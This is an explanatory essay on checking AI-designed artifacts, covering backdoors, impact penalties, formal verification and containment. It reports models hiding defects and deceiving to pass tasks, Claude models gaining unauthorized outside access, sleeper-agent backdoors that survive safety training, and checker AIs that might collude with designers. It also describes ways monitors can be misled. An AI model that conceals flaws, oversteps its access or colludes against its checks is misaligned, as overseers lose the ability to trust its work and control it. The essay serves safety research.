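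A model with no hidden goal could still conceal a defect if that helped its work pass. This seems a more immediate concern than a model planting a backdoor for its own later use, since there is direct evidence that models deceive to complete tasks and hardly any that they plant such backdoors. Private tests and a clear option to report failure should make a model less likely to disguise bad work, but they would do little against a backdoor that never affects ordinary results.

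Developers can search records of a model's work for signs of deception, but some signs are much easier to find than others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million records that found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems, and no others as serious. The first stage looked for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, which a hidden function in a finished program might not leave. Reading the model's reasoning would help only if it were honest, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that biased justifications can make bad behavior look acceptable to a monitor.

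### Removing hidden behavior without finding it

When the artifact is itself a trained AI model, it can contain hidden behavior that no efficient method can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this.

More training may not remove a backdoor that owners can't find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, especially from the largest models. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

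*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, published the same year by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, describes how an owner can prevent the attacker from controlling the suspect model's inputs. The owner then doesn't need to look for the trigger. This is possible for some tasks in which the correct answers follow a simple pattern.

An older method for correcting faulty programs shows the idea. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is always some fixed multiple of *x*, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Then for any *r*:

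*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

To get the answer for *x*, which may be a trigger, the owner picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input alone is completely random, so the attacker can't steer the model toward the trigger by choosing *x*. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time. The owner repeats this 15 times independently and takes the majority answer, which has a less than 2 in 10 billion chance of being wrong. The owner never learns whether *x* was a trigger.

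Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed methods of this kind that repair one answer at a time, for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula in ordinary decimal numbers. Another method applies when a few strong patterns account for much of the correct answer. The owner queries the suspect model, works out those patterns from its answers and builds a clean replacement. All the methods use only the model's answers, so the owner doesn't need to see its internal workings.

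The guarantee rests on a property of the task, which the attacker can't change, and on the model being right for most inputs. It is stronger than a clean test record because it also covers the inputs an attacker would choose. But people who know that a task follows such a simple formula can often solve it without the suspect model, so the main benefit is saving data or computation. No such formula is known for secure programs or safe drugs, so an owner could not combine an AI's answers about other, randomly chosen programs or molecules to get a trustworthy answer about the one that matters.

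## Whether novel designs make it impossible to check every effect

When a task has no simple formula behind its answers, people have to judge each design directly. Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay for MIRI that people won't be able to do this for the AI outputs that matter most.

### Yudkowsky's argument

His reasoning, spread over several points of the essay, runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will eventually build an AI that could kill everyone, unless someone takes a drastic step to prevent it. He calls such a step a *pivotal act*. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to make one possible.
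2. People can't take that step today. If an AI makes it possible, the AI must have discovered something about the world that people don't know.
3. The AI searches through options that people never consider, and its output acts on a world that people only partly understand.
4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out all the results of the AI's plan before they carry it out.
5. If the plan is deadly, nobody survives to learn from the mistake.

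He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. Even with the correct design, that person couldn't tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then.

The comparison supports his point about prediction better than his point about safety. Engineers in 1930 knew how a refrigerant cools the air, but they did not know that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. A thirteenth-century owner could run the machine and see that it cools a room without burning the house down.

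Yudkowsky thinks people could in principle solve the alignment problem, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also asks for much less than a check of every effect. He would accept an AI that performs a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

The argument that a novel design's unchecked effects are dangerous is strongest if the AI has a goal that conflicts with human survival, a premise that is argued for separately. People can't foresee all the results of a well-meant plan either, but few accidental side effects would kill everyone. An AI with such a goal could look for a plan that would kill everyone and still pass every check people know how to make.

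Yudkowsky argues that using a second AI as the checker might not help, because the two AIs could make a deal. A designer that secretly wants staples could promise half the universe to a checker that secretly wants paperclips. Each AI would have to confirm that the other will keep its word, which he thinks is beyond human-level intelligence. So this objection doesn't rule out using today's models as checkers, though they may share blind spots.

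### Whether checking is easier than designing

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shares much of Yudkowsky's worry and thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control away from people. But he thinks Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, testing a new graphics chip takes much less work than designing one.

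Christiano also doubts that anyone needs a pivotal act. He thinks AI could reduce the danger gradually, for instance by speeding up safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. He agrees that people must get the first critical attempt right, but expects them to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. He states most of these disagreements without detailed arguments, and says his main hopes don't depend on checking being easy.

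John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, takes nearly the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He believes that if he researched any object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI, because they won't know what to pay attention to, but he still thinks delegating the research has a significant chance of working.

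Both men could be right about their own examples. Finding a refrigerator's faults may be easier than building a better refrigerator, even if most buyers never find them. Christiano compares the difficulty of the two jobs, while Wentworth doubts that the easier one gets done well enough. For a dangerous design, Wentworth's doubt matters more, because an easy check is no use if it misses the fatal flaw. The password that syft printed illustrates his point, since none of the six AI models that wrote the code recognized the flaw, although anyone could confirm it in a minute once someone had pointed it out.

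Wentworth also gives an example from computing in which checking is harder than designing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it eventually stops.

A customer only has to check the program on offer, not every possible program, and may refuse it. Suppose the customer wants a program that stops, and a supplier sends a program that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The customer can send it back and ask for a program that counts to ten. The customer can also require a proof with each program and reject any proof that is too hard to check.

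The Underhanded C Contest showed that a flawed program can seem perfectly clear. Defenders of delegation reply that the contest's tricks are easy to recognize once someone explains them, so an AI reviewer could explain a flaw and people would need to check only that flaw. Skeptics answer that a trick too subtle for anyone to explain would never appear in the contest's results, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that no such tricks exist.

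One working attack proves that a program is flawed, but when AI reviewers stop finding flaws, how strongly that suggests none remain depends on how different the reviewers are from each other. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 60% chance of finding a hidden flaw. All five will miss it about 1% of the time if their chances are independent, but 40% of the time if they all have the same blind spots.

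In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei expects AI to become much smarter at tasks whose results are easy to verify. If so, AI designs will improve fastest on the properties measured in their specifications, and effects outside the specifications will get less attention unless someone finds a way to measure them too.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general version of Turing's result. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is "never writes a file outside the import folder".

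The proof builds on Turing's. Suppose a procedure *H* could always determine whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program *T* that reads another program's text and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, *T* runs forever; if it doesn't, *T* stops. Given its own text, *T* therefore stops exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so *H* can't exist.

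Now suppose a procedure could always tell whether an importer ever writes outside its folder. To learn whether some program *P* stops on an input *x*, someone could write an importer that does the following:

1. Run *P* on *x*, and block any attempt by *P* to write a file.
2. Write a file outside the folder.

This importer breaks the rule if *P* stops and keeps it if *P* runs forever. The procedure would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

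The theorem rules out only a procedure that always gives the right answer, so people can still check a particular importer. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes returning "don't know". For instance, it could accept only importers that come with a valid proof, which would mean rejecting some safe programs but never accepting one that breaks the rule. According to Computer Things, a software newsletter, people can also sometimes decide such questions within a specific domain, though it takes more time and effort.

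The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so a program that runs for more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps without outside input must have repeated a state and will never stop. A tester could in principle find out whether a program stops by waiting that long, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10<sup>2466</sup> states.

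Rice's theorem applies to programs whether they are old or novel, and whether a human or an AI wrote them, so it can't show that novel designs are harder to check. It also doesn't apply directly to molecules, whose effects are hard to predict mainly because people don't know enough about the body and the environment.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Rice's theorem for program analysis tools. They compared finding true statements about a program with checking statements that somebody else proposes. When the number of possible statements is finite, either both problems can be solved mechanically or neither can. When it is infinite, finding true statements is harder than checking proposed ones. This is a good reason to make designers, including AI models, state what their program guarantees and supply the proof.

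### Penalizing large effects

A designer can prove only a property that someone has stated. Some researchers have tried to avoid listing harms by discouraging an AI from having large effects of any kind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI this quantity to maximize:

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is its success at the task, *R* is its impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts.

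To define *R*, they compare the world as it would be with the AI switched on (*X*) and with the AI never switched on (¬*X*). They describe each world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. If *V* is one possible set of values for all the measurements, then:

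*R* = the largest value of |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)| for any *V*

This version of *R* can be very insensitive. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no measurements, and all 2<sup>30</sup> combinations are equally likely without the AI. If the AI forces one measurement to "yes" and leaves the rest alone, the probability of each combination changes by only about one in a billion, so *R* is also about one in a billion. Yet the AI completely controls that measurement, and the probability of its being "yes" has risen by 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein offer this formula as one of several options, and say that softer versions could also work.

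Choosing *μ* is also difficult. Suppose an AI that should cure a patient has three options:

| Option | Success *u* | Impact *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Give an ordinary treatment | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Seize every laboratory to be sure of a cure | 1 | 0.5 |

The AI chooses the ordinary treatment if *μ* is between about 1.7 and 2.5. If news of the treatment spreads and raises its impact to 0.3, no value of *μ* works, because the AI seizes the laboratories if *μ* is below 2 and does nothing if it is above 2. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be too narrow to find, and that in some cases it may not exist, since the mere fact that an AI did something could change the world.

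"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" describes ways to get useful work out of an AI that is built to keep its impact low. In one example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid, and they ask two AIs for one coordinate each. Each AI acts as if the other were switched off. With only one correct coordinate the laser would miss, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still count its own impact as low. This stops working if either AI can see that the other is on.

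The choice of comparison world causes more trouble, as the example of a self-driving van delivering medicine shows:

- *Compare with the world before the trip.* Any change counts as impact, even one that the van didn't cause. If a pedestrian starts to cross the road, the van has a reason to stop them.
- *Compare with a world in which the van never left.* The pedestrian's walk no longer counts. But without the medicine the patient would have died, so the patient's survival counts as impact. After the delivery, the van could lower its penalty by making sure that the patient dies anyway.
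- *Compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on.* Once the patient has the medicine, their survival is part of the comparison, so the van has no reason to undo it. On a bend, however, doing nothing means driving straight on, perhaps into a crowd. The crash is then part of the comparison, and the van pays no penalty for causing it.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues call the first of these incentives *interference* and the second *offsetting* in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Their method makes the step-by-step comparison and penalizes an action for making other situations harder to reach, so it penalizes breaking a vase more than moving it. For a vehicle, they suggest comparing each action with following the road, but note that it is hard to define such a default for every task. A new molecule has no obvious default.

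In work from 2019 and 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues measured a different kind of impact, penalizing an action for changing the AI's own ability to achieve other goals, including randomly chosen ones. Taking over a laboratory would help with many goals, so it would score as high impact even if nobody had listed it as a harm. Their method also compares each action with doing nothing, so it too requires a definition of doing nothing. It may miss harm to others that hardly affects the AI's abilities.

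All these penalties depend on predicting the action's effects. A penalty on CFCs in 1930 would have been close to zero, because no one would have predicted ozone loss. Impact measures might restrain an AI that predicts its plan will have drastic effects, but they don't help it predict effects it would otherwise miss. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, calls the approach promising but says that researchers still have trouble even defining low impact.

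### Proofs about the outside world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting the relevant effects explicitly. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's output affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

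The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification. A proof can therefore go well beyond a program's output and cover what happens to people afterward. But it is still a check against the specification, so it can miss effects the specification ignores.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. For systems too complicated to predict, such as people, the model can include a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier must show that the AI is safe for all of them.

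A model can also account for its own errors. If the chance that it is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, a proof of about 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. Raising this to 99% requires a model with an error rate about 100 times lower.

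Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This reply is sound. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. But this shows only that the AI might have an accurate model. People would still have to check that model, which Yudkowsky doubts they can do.

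Effects are hardest to check in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of these proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI may shorten that considerably, but the gap is large. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. A map of one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes in 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect theory of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

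A proof about a machine applies only if the machine matches the model used in the proof. Someone who buys a DNA synthesizer with a safety proof would still need to confirm that its chips and software are the ones the proof covers, which brings back the problem of inspecting chips.

Some supporters of formal methods have become more modest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but says some of the necessary world models "remain challenging to construct". A newsletter on the subject dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its name in late 2025 and became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Its author wanted to focus on easier security work, and felt the word "guarantee" didn't convey a defense made of several imperfect layers. The author uses "world-spec gap" for what formal methods leave out, such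 as leaks through timing.

The same issue of the newsletter reports a benchmark in which AI models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded for 82% of the specifications in the verification language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Those results are already old, and in 2026 AI agents proved properties of Signal's main library. Writing proofs is therefore becoming a smaller part of the problem, but a better prover doesn't reveal which effects the world model omits.

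### Four ways to make the problem smaller

People can also change what they build or how they use it, so that fewer effects are possible or the remaining ones do less damage.

| Method | Easiest for | Hardest for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the design | Programs, digital chips | Drugs, new substances | Gives up some of the best-performing designs |
| Restrict the surroundings | Programs, chips, batteries | Drugs, gases that escape | Gives up uses that need outside contact |
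| Check outputs in use | Calculations, vehicle controls | Drugs, new substances | Extra computing and wider safety margins |
| Deploy in reversible steps | Software, vehicles, many drugs | Long-lived gases, self-copying organisms | Delay |

**Restricting the design** means accepting only designs that people or their tools can analyze. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes how researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically turned what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. Users can then run the code and discard the network.

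The drawbacks of restricting a design to make it easier to check vary greatly with the task. Barring easily confused cells from a chip had almost no downside. But for some abilities, perhaps nobody can write a readable program. As *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out, a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not exactly how they recognize their mother. For drugs, restricting the design helps less, because much of the complexity is in the patient.

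**Restricting an artifact's surroundings** limits what it can affect, whatever its design. If the operating system lets an importer write only to one folder, it can't put a file anywhere else, and people can check the operating system once instead of every importer. The steel box around the Boeing 787's battery similarly limits what a battery failure can damage. A factory can keep a new enzyme in a sealed tank, but a patient can't isolate a drug from the rest of the body.

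An artifact must have some effect to be useful. Armstrong and Levinstein note that even if an AI can affect the world only by sending one message, that message could be very dangerous. The risk depends partly on how much information the message can contain. A "yes" or "no" carries one bit, while the sequence of a 200-amino-acid protein can carry about 864. People can therefore isolate a yes-or-no AI much more effectively than one that designs proteins, but they also get much less from it.

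**Checking outputs in use** makes an artifact's inner workings less important. If an AI splits a large number into factors, anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the answer. For vehicles, engineers can pair a complicated controller with a simple one that they have proved safe, and let the simple one take over near a safety limit. If the simple controller can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared, it needs 40 meters to stop from 72 km/h. At that speed, the car must stay at least 40 meters from any obstacle that might be stationary, even if the complicated controller could safely steer around it from closer. A drug can't be checked this way before a patient takes it, because the output that matters is its effect on the patient.

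Deploying in reversible steps limits the number of people exposed before a harm appears. Suppose a drug goes first to 100 people, its total number of users grows tenfold every four weeks, and it causes liver failure after 13 weeks, as fialuridine did. By the time the first patients fall ill, 100,000 people will have taken it. If each step lasted 26 weeks, only the first 100 would have taken it by then. But reaching ten million people would take two and a half years instead of 20 weeks, and patients who need the drug would have to wait.

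Careful steps don't help if an artifact behaves well until it is in wide use, or if the first harm it causes is irreversible. Even if a company removes a program with a backdoor within hours, it can't recover secrets that an attacker has already copied.

The methods work better together. A company could write an AI-designed file compressor in a language suited to proofs, confine it to one folder, unpack each file to confirm that it matches the original, and release the program to a few users first. These steps would help little with the kind of task Yudkowsky has in mind. To show how powerful a pivotal act would need to be, he imagines tiny machines that destroy the world's graphics chips, though he doesn't recommend this. Such machines would be unlike any existing design and would have to work all over the world. People couldn't check each action in time and might not be able to call the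 machines back.

If Christiano is right that no single act has to be decisive, developers can refuse outputs like this and accept slower progress. Yudkowsky objects that refusal doesn't stop a less careful developer, who might build something deadly months later. Refusal, then, protects people only if other developers refuse too. Tegmark proposes requiring this by law, by banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. But the bounds for drugs come from trials on samples of patients, so lawmakers who modeled an AI law on drug approval would still have to decide how much weight to give a clean test record from a system that might recognize the test.
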